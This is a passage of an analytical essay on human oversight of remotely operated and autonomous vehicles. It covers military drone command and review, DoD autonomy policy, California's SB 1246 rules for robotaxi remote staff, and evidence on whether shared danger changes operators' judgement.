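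One remedy would be to let any observer halt an attack but only one named commander resume it. This suits decisions that can wait better than attacks on moving targets, where a nervous observer could let a real attacker escape by calling a halt.

Some powers to stop a drone are too dangerous to share widely. Many large drones have a flight termination system, which deliberately brings the aircraft down to limit the harm it could do. According to Hobbs, the first Global Hawk lost came down because someone sent the termination message by mistake. Guidelines he wrote with a colleague recommend that termination require two separate and dissimilar actions, with warnings to the crew before the final one. It makes sense to give more people the power to make a drone hold fire than the power to crash it, because holding fire is usually reversible and crashing is not.

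### What a reviewer needs afterwards

To judge a remote operator, a reviewer needs a timestamped recording of the operator's screen. The drone's camera recording isn't enough, because the operator may have seen a delayed, compressed or frozen version of the picture. Without the screen recording, the reviewer may blame the operator for missing an object that the screen never showed, or blame the link for the operator's mistake of judgement.

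When a pilot delegates decisions to software, the reviewer also has to examine the software's choices. This requires records of the pilot's order, the software version, the sensor data and why the software rejected other options. A control centre can store more data than a drone, but it can record only what the drone sends. If jamming cuts the link, the record of the most important minutes may exist only aboard a drone that has crashed in enemy territory.

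### What the Pentagon requires

The main US rules for these weapons are in the Department of Defense's 2012 directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. As of March 2026, its latest revision was from January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The 2023 edition covers the design, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. According to the department's summary, the weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Anyone who authorises, directs or operates them must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement, and the weapons must have performed reliably under realistic conditions.

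"Appropriate" is a broad term. The directive requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, which is oversight of the design. It does not require a person to approve each shot or a second person to watch each attack, nor does it specify whether the person approving shots should be in a cockpit or a centre.

The directive also excludes unarmed platforms, whether people operate them remotely or from aboard. In Uruzgan the helicopters did the killing, and the crew of an unarmed surveillance drone could have sent the same misleading reports. Rules about who may fire would do little to correct such errors.

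According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, required the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The update was due by 3 September. On 24 July Just Security still described it as pending, and argued that the directive needed tighter definitions rather than a complete overhaul. Yearly review would help the rules keep up with the software, but it would also give each administration a regular chance to loosen them.

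Other Pentagon decisions in 2026 pointed towards fewer outside limits. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. In February and March the department took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. As oversight, a supplier's contract can forbid a whole class of uses in advance but can't stop a particular attack. The rules that the Senate panel approved would come from Congress instead, but the panel's approval does not make them law.

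In a June letter about the directive, US Senator Gallego (2026) asked the department how it was balancing rapid adoption against enemy attempts to trick weapons into causing friendly fire or killing civilians. He also asked what would protect civilians in countries that host US forces. These questions make the fourth ability more important, because after such an incident investigators would have to distinguish between an operator's mistake, a software fault and deliberate deception, which they could not do from a video of the explosion.

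### Civil rules for remote pilots

Civil aviation law mostly relies on one responsible pilot. The Chicago Convention of 1944, the treaty behind most international aviation rules, forbids flying a pilotless aircraft over another country without its special authorisation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency created by the treaty, later added standards for licensing remote pilots. Licensing lets an authority check a pilot's competence before a flight and punish misconduct afterwards, but it gives nobody a way to intervene during the flight.

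In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) Part 107, which covers most commercial drones under 55 pounds, makes a remote pilot in command directly responsible for each flight. Unless the FAA grants a waiver, the pilot may fly only one drone at a time and must keep it within sight. A visual observer may help but is not required for most flights. Pilots must report serious injuries, and damage above $500 to other people's property, within ten days. Part 107 does not require a flight recorder.

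A separate FAA rule requires most of these drones to broadcast their identity and position, along with the position of the control station or the take-off point. Police can use the broadcast to find the operator, but they can't see the operator's screen or stop the drone.

Larger drones have stricter conditions. Hobbs notes that in 2013 the FAA said each drone in shared civil airspace would need a pilot who followed air traffic control's instructions. No pilot would be allowed to control more than one drone, and no drone would be allowed to operate autonomously. Air traffic controllers could then oversee the drone from outside, since they could see it on radar and tell its pilot to turn.

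The one-pilot rule suits delivery fleets poorly, and the FAA has allowed some companies to put one pilot in charge of many drones. In August 2025 it proposed a more general change for flights beyond the operator's sight. The company would hold most of the responsibility, through an operations supervisor and flight coordinators, and individual drones would not need a traditional pilot. This matches how a control centre works. A regulator would then have to examine the company's staffing, software and records, since no single pilot would have made all the decisions.

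A distant pilot can also work under another country's laws. Hobbs points out that companies could outsource remote piloting to almost anywhere, as airlines have done with maintenance, and could hand control from one time zone to another so that fewer pilots worked at night. Rested pilots would be safer, but an investigator may find it harder to question a pilot or seize a recording abroad.

### California's SB 1246

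California's SB 1246 sets a location rule for road vehicles. Governor Gavin Newsom approved it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2028. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), treats three kinds of worker differently.

| Worker | What the worker does | Location and licence |
|---|---|---|
| Remote driver | Brakes, steers, accelerates or shifts gear in real time | In the United States, with a licence valid in California for that type of vehicle |
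| Remote assistant | Gives information, advice or revised goals, or tells the car to fall back to a safe state | No location or licence rule in the new law |
| Local incident technician | Deals with crashes, stranded cars and requests from emergency services | At the scene, with authority to move or tow the vehicle |

The distinction between remote assistants and remote drivers matters most for Waymo, whose overseas staff are assistants. If they only give advice, the law lets Waymo keep them overseas. Tesla's staff count as remote drivers under the law whenever they steer a car themselves.

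The legislature says in its findings that people who provide "remote input" must also be in the United States, to reduce the risk of longer delays, but the binding section mentions only remote drivers. An earlier version also covered assistants, according to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that the bill imposed the same requirements on two very different jobs. It also objected to a minimum of one remote worker for every three passenger vehicles, which would have required about 1,000 people on duty for Waymo's fleet instead of 70. The final text drops that ratio.

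The foundation is right that steering and assisting are different jobs, and a location rule makes more sense for people who steer. But assistants also need to know local traffic rules, as the school-bus case shows, so a licensing rule for them would have been easier to defend.

The law also gives outsiders more ways to intervene. California already requires companies to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, and the person who answers must be able to immobilise the car or have it moved. Police or fire crews can also send a message ordering cars out of an area, and the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid it within two minutes. From July 2028, companies will also have to:

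- staff their centres so that remote workers can respond immediately to every request for support, except when a wider telecommunications failure prevents it
- send a technician immediately after certain incidents or when emergency services ask for one
- tell local authorities where their cars are if a shared failure disables many of them

The staffing duty addresses the backlog that stopped Waymo's cars in San Francisco. Its wording is demanding, since even a one-minute wait for an answer is arguably not an immediate response. The law's author, Senator Dave Cortese, wants emergency crews to have "a direct line to someone who can act", according to his office's *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*.

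The penalties are weaker because violations are not crimes, though cities and counties can sue, according to CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026). A court can impose up to $10,000 for each car that obstructs an emergency for more than 30 minutes after an official asks for a technician. A car that held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, as one did in San Francisco, would pass that limit only if an official had asked within the first ten minutes.

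In the meantime, the DMV's April 2026 rules apply. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) calls them the most significant update since the state first permitted driverless testing and deployment in 2018.

SB 1246 combines remote control with local presence. The remote worker can respond in seconds, and a local technician can deal with whatever the remote worker cannot fix. Drone operators would find the local part harder to copy, since nobody can send a technician to an aircraft in flight.

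### The number the companies withheld

Companies will have to give the DMV quarterly records of technicians' response times, crashes, obstructions and similar events, and the DMV will publish summaries for each company. The law does not require companies to report how often remote staff help a car that then drives on normally.

All seven companies refused to give this figure to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The office argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy. It finds Tesla's refusal especially worrying because Tesla's staff can drive the cars.

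In their replies, the companies all played down the importance of remote staff, saying that their software can drive safely without them and would ignore dangerous advice. Several added that a car that can't reach its staff in time will usually pull over. Markey's office goes a little too far in taking this as an admission that the cars depend on human help, because even a car that rarely needs help needs a safe plan for when help doesn't come. But nobody can check the companies' assurances without numbers.

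How often cars ask for help matters even if assistants rarely make mistakes. If one answer in 10,000 is dangerous, a fleet of 3,000 cars that each ask for help once an hour will receive a dangerous answer about every 3.3 hours. If each car asks once every four hours, the interval is about 13 hours. An outsider who knows the error rate but not the number of requests cannot work out how often a fleet receives dangerous answers.

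Publishing only a total count of remote help could discourage caution, because a company whose cars request confirmation when a situation is slightly uncertain would look worse than one whose cars proceed without it. A total would also combine a question about a dark traffic light with a remote worker steering a car off a road. Companies could avoid most of this problem by publishing separate counts for each kind of help, along with the number of answers that the car rejected and the number that later proved wrong. None of the companies gave Markey such a breakdown, though they could have.

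### What would settle the question

Researchers could run the same simulated mission with several kinds of oversight and plant problems in it, such as a child in a target vehicle or a hospital's coordinates in an attack order. Some operators would work alone. Others would have one reviewer with authority to stop them, five observers with no clear leader, or five observers with one named commander. Half of the teams would work in a control centre, and the rest in a cockpit simulator with a radio link to headquarters that the researchers would sometimes cut.

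Researchers should measure the time between someone first noticing an error and the operator stopping, since in Uruzgan the analysts noticed an error and the attack still went ahead. They should also count the proper attacks that observers stopped by mistake. If one reviewer with authority did as well as five observers, a fighter with a second crew member might match a remote control centre. If teams in cockpits did much worse whenever the link failed, commanders would have a strong reason to limit what a pilot may order while out of contact.

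The armed forces could fill a gap in the real-world record by publishing how many attacks they called off because an observer objected, who objected and how long it took, with sensitive details removed. Robotaxi regulators could ask for a random sample of remote-assistance sessions, each showing the picture on the assistant's screen, the assistant's answer and what the car did next. Independent reviewers could then judge the answers without relying on crashes to find the bad ones.

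## Whether sharing the danger changes the operator's judgement

Supervisors, recordings and licences give an operator reasons to be careful. A pilot aboard the aircraft also risks dying in a crash, which aviation researchers call *shared fate*.

Joslin worries mainly about passengers. If a remote pilot takes over an airliner or an air taxi, someone safe in an office decides how much risk the people in the cabin will run. Suppose a storm covers the destination, and the nearest alternative airport is an hour away and expensive to divert to. A pilot aboard who tries to land anyway runs the same risk as the passengers, while a remote pilot who does so risks a damaged career and a guilty conscience.

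The opposing argument is that danger can make judgement worse. An operator who may be shot down has a reason to fire first or to leave before checking the target again, while one in no danger can wait for a clearer picture and give up the aircraft to protect other people. The Kunduz gunship's targeting, for instance, became less accurate after its crew moved away from a suspected missile threat.

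The two arguments are about different dangers. An operator can die in an aircraft crash or an enemy attack, and where the operator sits affects the two risks differently.

| Where the operator is | In danger if the drone crashes | In danger from the enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Distant control centre | No | Rarely |
| Crewed aircraft flying with the drone | No, unless they collide | Yes |
| Ground at the scene | Only if it falls nearby | Yes |
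| Aboard the drone | Yes | Yes |

A fighter pilot can lose a collaborative combat aircraft and fly home unhurt. Shared fate applies only to people aboard the machine itself, so it gives no reason to expect a pilot in a cockpit to take better care of the drone than a crew in a control centre would.

### Emergencies with nobody aboard

When an engine fails in a crewed aircraft, the pilot looks for an airport, then for anywhere else to land. Hobbs points out that such a landing can count as a success even if it damages the aircraft, as long as the occupants are unhurt. When nobody is aboard, only people on the ground or in other aircraft are at risk. The remote pilot can still try for a runway, but can also ditch the drone, release a parachute if it has one, or crash it deliberately.

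A drone with a dead engine might have just enough height to glide across a town to a runway, or it could come down in a lake before reaching the town. A pilot aboard might choose the runway because ditching can be fatal, while a remote pilot can choose the lake and lose only the aircraft. Usually a pilot who wants to survive also protects the people below, since both are safer if the aircraft doesn't crash. Their interests conflict only when the pilot's best chance of survival puts somebody else at risk.

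According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, when a Reaper's starter-generator, which supplies its electrical power, failed, the crew programmed the aircraft to return to base. A second crew took over, saw that the battery was very low and put the aircraft in a holding pattern. It could have become unstable as the power ran out, so the commander of the air campaign ordered the crew to fly it into international waters. The crew could do this from the ground at no risk to themselves, but if a pilot had been aboard, the commander would have had to weigh the risks of ejecting over the sea.

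Remote pilots may not always use this freedom well. Hobbs describes a "manned mindset" that leads pilots to try to save the aircraft and its occupants, and says it may not carry over to drones. A remote pilot who learned to fly in a cockpit might take too many risks with people on the ground to save an empty aircraft. One who never had that training might give up on a drone that could have landed. Hobbs thinks cockpit experience probably gives remote pilots useful attitudes, but he leaves open whether the lack of shared fate affects their decisions.

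### "Yeah, we crashed"

Joslin thinks sharing the danger does change the operator's judgement. He writes that accident reports show a "somewhat laissez-faire and disconnected attitude" among remote pilots, and that this has led to unnecessarily risky manoeuvres. He quotes transcripts from US military drone crashes. In one, a crew member says they aren't sure what the aircraft is doing, then says, "Yeah, we crashed." In another, someone says, "Okay, I think it just fell out of the sky."

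The transcripts are weaker evidence than they seem. By the time the crews made these remarks, their aircraft were out of control or nearly so, and they may have sounded calm because of their training or because they could do nothing more. A crew who don't know what their aircraft is doing may care about the danger but lack information. The transcripts also come only from crashes. To show that distance makes crews careless, Joslin would need to compare these crews with remote crews who saved their aircraft, and with cockpit crews in similar trouble.

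Joslin makes a better argument when he reports that remote pilots manoeuvre less aggressively if their control station reproduces some of the aircraft's motion, though he doesn't name the studies. He attributes the change to a sensation of shared fate, and suggests that other cockpit sensations and virtual reality could give remote pilots a "virtual shared fate".

But a moving seat also lets the pilot feel how hard the aircraft is turning. Pilots might fly more gently because they notice that a turn is too steep, without being any more afraid of crashing. If pilots lack this information, a clear display of the forces on the aircraft might work as well as a moving seat. The display wouldn't help much if what they lack is a personal stake, and a seat that cannot hurt them might stop working once they got used to it.

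### Do remote crews crash more?

Crewed aircraft crash less often than drones, as we would expect if sharing the danger makes pilots careful. In Hobbs's figures for 2015, Reapers crashed almost ten times as often as crewed aircraft. Air Force Times' *Air Force's costliest accidents, maintainer injuries rose in 2023* (2024) gives newer figures, which use broader measures. A Class A accident kills or permanently disables someone, destroys an aircraft or costs at least $2.5 million. Class B covers less serious accidents, such as those that cause between $600,000 and $2.5 million in damage.

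| US Air Force accidents per 100,000 flying hours | Remotely piloted | Crewed | Remote rate ÷ crewed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft destroyed, 2015 | 4.0 (MQ-9 only) | 0.41 | 9.8 |
| Class A, fiscal year 2023 | 2.91 | 1.18 | 2.5 |
| Class B, fiscal year 2023 | 0.23 | 1.95 | 0.12 |

The remote aircraft had about two and a half times as many Class A accidents per flight hour, but only about an eighth as many Class B accidents, which are less serious. Differences between the aircraft probably explain this better than the pilots' distance from danger, which would have to raise one rate and lower the other. A fault that damages a fighter can destroy a single-engine drone, which would add to Class A. Drones probably have fewer Class B accidents because they have no crew to injure and fewer parts expensive enough for minor damage to qualify. Six of the ten aircraft the Air Force lost that year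 were MQ-9s.

The first two ratios don't show that the gap shrank between 2015 and 2023, because they measure different things. More recent figures are incomplete. The Air Force had recorded three Class A accidents to uncrewed aircraft in 2025 by 5 August, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Lost $13M Drone in Mediterranean After Propeller Fell Off* (2025), but its public accident data for the MQ-9 stopped at 2021. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents* reports that the service's 2025 total for crewed and uncrewed aircraft was its lowest in a decade, and that the rate was lower still in the first months of 2026. By late May, though, 14 of its aircraft had been destroyed that year. The war in Iran added to those losses, and a count that included aircraft shot down would be a poor measure of how carefully pilots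 flew.

The comparison also depends on which crewed aircraft is used and whether accidents are counted by the hour or by the flight. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Air Force drones had 3.8 Class A accidents per 100,000 hours in the 2011 fiscal year, which an analyst at the service's safety centre said was lower than the rate for the F-16. The F-16 also has one engine, but its pilot is on board. Counting by the hour favours drones, however, because their flights are long, and take-offs and landings are risky. If a drone flight lasts 20 hours and a crewed flight two, the 2023 rates work out to about 58 Class A accidents per 100,000 drone flights and 2.4 per 100,000 crewed flights. The drone rate is then about 25 times the crewed rate, compared with 2.5 times when accidents are counted by the hour.

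Many crashes have causes that a frightened pilot could not have prevented. The drone lost in the Mediterranean had a worn ring in its propeller assembly, a type of part with a history of failure. The starter-generator that brought down the Reaper in international waters was the third to cause a crash since December 2014. Task & Purpose reported that investigators in another case suspected a wire in the fuel system had rubbed until it short-circuited and shut off the fuel supply. These failures fit Hobbs's point about uncertified parts and missing backup systems.

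Sharing the danger may still affect decisions made before take-off. The drone with the suspected wiring fault was on a 19-hour mission, its first with a new engine, and had not had a shakedown flight. A crew on board might have insisted on one. Commanders also send MQ-9s in place of crewed aircraft because losing one costs less and kills no crew, experts told Task & Purpose. A higher accident rate can therefore result from sensible choices about which aircraft to risk. Deliberate losses count too, including the Reaper that its crew flew into the sea to avoid a worse crash.

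Comparing drones with earlier drones avoids some of these problems, because both had remote operators. In its 2011 figures, the safety centre attributed improving drone accident rates to design changes and re-engineering. Better machines can evidently close part of the gap in accident rates without putting anyone aboard. The figures do not show how much of the rest is due to pilots being out of danger.

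### Civilian casualties in Afghanistan

An operator who is in no danger and can watch a target for hours should, on the opposing argument, harm fewer civilians. Larry Lewis, an analyst who studied civilian casualties for the US military's Joint Staff, found otherwise. He examined air operations in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011. Geographical Imaginations' *Drones and civilian casualties in Afghanistan* (2013) quotes his unclassified summary, which reported two results:

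- Drone strikes caused "close to the same number of civilian casualties per incident" as crewed aircraft.
- Drone strikes were "an order of magnitude", or about ten times, more likely to cause civilian casualties "per engagement".

Lewis did not define "incident" or "engagement" in the public summary, and the rest of the study was classified. The two results are consistent if an engagement is any attack and an incident is an attack that harmed civilians. For example, crewed aircraft and drones might each make 1,000 attacks, with 10 of the crewed attacks and 100 of the drone attacks harming civilians. If those attacks harmed an average of three civilians each, the figures per incident would be the same, but the drones' rate per engagement would be ten times as high.

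Geographical Imaginations quotes a Guardian report that drones had caused "10 times more civilian casualties" than crewed fighters. This compares total casualties rather than the rate per attack, and is probably wrong. Drones accounted for about 5–6% of the weapons that aircraft released in Afghanistan. If they made the same share of attacks, and each attack was ten times as likely to harm civilians, they would have been responsible for a little over a third of the harmful attacks. Crewed aircraft would have been responsible for the rest because they attacked far more often.

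In a 2013 article, Lewis and Sarah Holewinski, who then ran the Center for Civilians in Conflict, attributed the difference partly to drone operators and analysts having received too little training in how to avoid harming civilians. More training would have meant less time for missions, and demand for drones was growing quickly. Predator flying hours tripled from about 79,000 in fiscal year 2007 to 239,000 in fiscal year 2011, so many of the people involved were probably new to the work.

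The comparison is also weak evidence about the effect of personal danger. Insurgents in Afghanistan had few weapons that could reach a jet at high altitude, so many pilots of crewed aircraft were also fairly safe from enemy fire. Some crewed strikes also depended on remote crews. An attack like the one in Uruzgan, where helicopters fired based on a Predator crew's reports, would count as a crewed strike. The study is good evidence that remote crews do not automatically take better care of civilians, but it doesn't show that being safe made them careless.

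### Thirty times, fifty-nine times

Later comparisons produced even larger ratios. Zenko and Wolf, in *Are Drones More Precise Than Manned Aircraft?*, estimate that a drone strike is roughly thirty times more likely to kill a civilian than an airstrike by a crewed aircraft. For drones, they averaged the counts of three organisations that track drone strikes. For other airstrikes, they used official strike totals for Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan, and estimates of deaths from the Pentagon, the monitoring group Airwars and the United Nations. They acknowledge that none of these sources is wholly reliable.

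Soon afterwards the Obama administration published its own count of civilians killed outside conventional war zones. According to E-International Relations, that count implied more than 59 times as many civilian deaths per strike as the official figures for Iraq and Syria. If the military missed many of the deaths in Iraq and Syria, the true ratio would be smaller.

These two ratios reflect different kinds of war as much as different kinds of aircraft. In Pakistan and Yemen, the United States often used drones to hunt particular people in places where it had few troops. In Iraq and Syria, many strikes hit vehicles and fighting positions along a front line, and armed drones carried out some of them. Zenko and Wolf suspect that the usual error was misidentification, in which an accurate missile hits the wrong person. A pilot overhead, working from the same intelligence, could make the same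 mistake.

Lewis's comparison is more useful because it covers a single country and period, though he didn't publish a breakdown by type of target. The best evidence on the effect of distance comes from comparing remote crews with one another. *Drone Strikes in Pakistan*, a report by CNA, a research organisation that advises the US military, found that civilian harm in the Pakistan campaign fell over several years. The operators were remote throughout, so something other than distance must have caused the fall. According to Just Security, the same research found a higher rate of civilian casualties in the CIA's drone programme in Pakistan than in the Pentagon's in Afghanistan. Both programmes used remote operators, so that difference must also have had another cause, such as the targets, the intelligence or the rules.

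CNA blames the Afghan result on a failure to address factors other than the aircraft. Training and the type of mission clearly matter, and both can change without changing where the operator sits. Distance could still add to the harm, but none of these comparisons measures how much.

### Detachment and stress

In 2010 Philip Alston, then the United Nations' investigator of unlawful killings, warned that drone operators could develop a "Playstation" mentality to killing because they work far from the people they attack and see them only on screens. Others argue that screens bring operators too close. A drone crew may watch a man with his family for days, kill him and then watch people collect the body, whereas a bomber crew may see its target briefly from high above.

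If operators were detached, they should suffer less than pilots in the war zone. Jean Otto and Bryant Webber compared the medical records of 709 US Air Force drone pilots with those of 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft who had deployed to Iraq or Afghanistan, from late 2003 to 2011. Drone pilots had 25.0 new mental health diagnoses or instances of counselling per 1,000 person-years, compared with 15.9 for the others. After Otto and Webber adjusted for age, deployments, time in service and earlier mental health problems, the drone pilots' rate was 1.1 times that of the other pilots, with a plausible range from 0.9 to 1.5.

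The adjusted result fits neither the idea that drone pilots are numb nor the idea that close viewing harms them more than combat flying would. Pilots may also hide symptoms from military doctors, since a diagnosis can stop them flying. In an anonymous survey of 1,084 Air Force drone operators, Wayne Chappelle and colleagues (2014) found that 4.3% reported symptoms meeting the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder. They compared this with less than 1% in drone operators' medical records and 10–18% among troops returning from deployment. A later survey by Chappelle's group found severe symptoms in 1.6%.

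Operators in the later survey named understaffing, extra duties, shift work and long hours as their main sources of stress. An exhausted operator may not be morally troubled, so high stress alone doesn't disprove the claim of detachment. These studies also measured operators' health rather than their decisions, and one of two equally distressed crews could still fire much more readily than the other.

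Geographical Imaginations offers a different account of how screens affect judgement. Drone crews like to say they are 18 inches from the battlefield, the distance from the eye to the screen. On this view, the video draws them into the lives of the American troops they are protecting, so they begin to see almost any Afghan nearby as a threat. This fits the Predator crew at Uruzgan, who doubted reports of children, though the account draws heavily on that case. If the account is right, making operators feel closer to the fight, as Joslin suggests for pilots with passengers, could make armed drones more dangerous to civilians.

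### Experiments on harming at a distance

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in the early 1960s are the best-known test of whether distance makes it easier to hurt someone. An experimenter told participants to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks, which the participants didn't know were fake. Milgram varied how close the victim was, with 40 participants in each version.

| Where the victim was | Participants who went to the highest shock |
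|---|---|
| Next room, heard only pounding on the wall | 65% |
| Next room, heard protesting | 62.5% |
| Same room | 40% |
| Same room, with the participant pressing the victim's hand onto a plate | 30% |

Obedience fell most when the victim was in the same room. In 2017 Abraham Rutchick and colleagues reported a similar pattern among people operating a machine they believed killed ladybirds. Those who operated it over a video link tried to kill more ladybirds than those in the same room as the machine.

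Both experiments support the idea that distance from a victim weakens restraint, but neither put the participants in any danger, so they don't test the effect of sharing it. They also apply imperfectly to aircraft, because a pilot several miles above a target is separated from the victim too, and a drone operator's camera may give a much better view of the victim's face. Rutchick's result is closer to drone work because it involved video, but killing an insect for an experimenter is very different from attacking a person under the laws of war.

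### Separating danger from distance

Researchers could test whether a personal stake changes a pilot's decisions without risking anyone's life. They could put remote pilots in identical simulators, with the same picture, delay and motion, and give one group a penalty for crashing, such as losing a large bonus. Another group would have no penalty but better information about the forces on the aircraft. Both groups would face the same storms, engine failures and choices between landing on a runway and in a lake. If only the penalty changed their decisions, Joslin would be right that a personal stake matters. If better information had just as much effect, engineers could get the benefit without putting anyone aboard. A small effect would be hard to interpret, because losing a bonus is a weak substitute for the risk of death.

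Aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot aboard would allow a more realistic test. Each pilot could fly the same aircraft from the cockpit and from the ground, while instructors simulated faults at a safe height. Researchers would record how much risk each pilot accepted before turning back, and how often the pilot endangered people below to protect the aircraft.

Armed forces could study harm to civilians using records they already have. When troops call for air support, the aircraft that answers is often whichever one is nearby. Analysts could match drone and crewed attacks from the same area and months, with the same rules of engagement, similar targets and weapons, and equally trained crews. They would need to investigate every attack in the same way and record how long someone had watched the target first. They could then split the crewed attacks into those made within reach of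 enemy weapons and those made safely above them. If crews in danger harmed civilians more often than safe crews, danger would be making judgement worse. If both crewed groups harmed civilians equally often and remote crews did so more often, the cause would more likely be distance, or what operators see through a camera.
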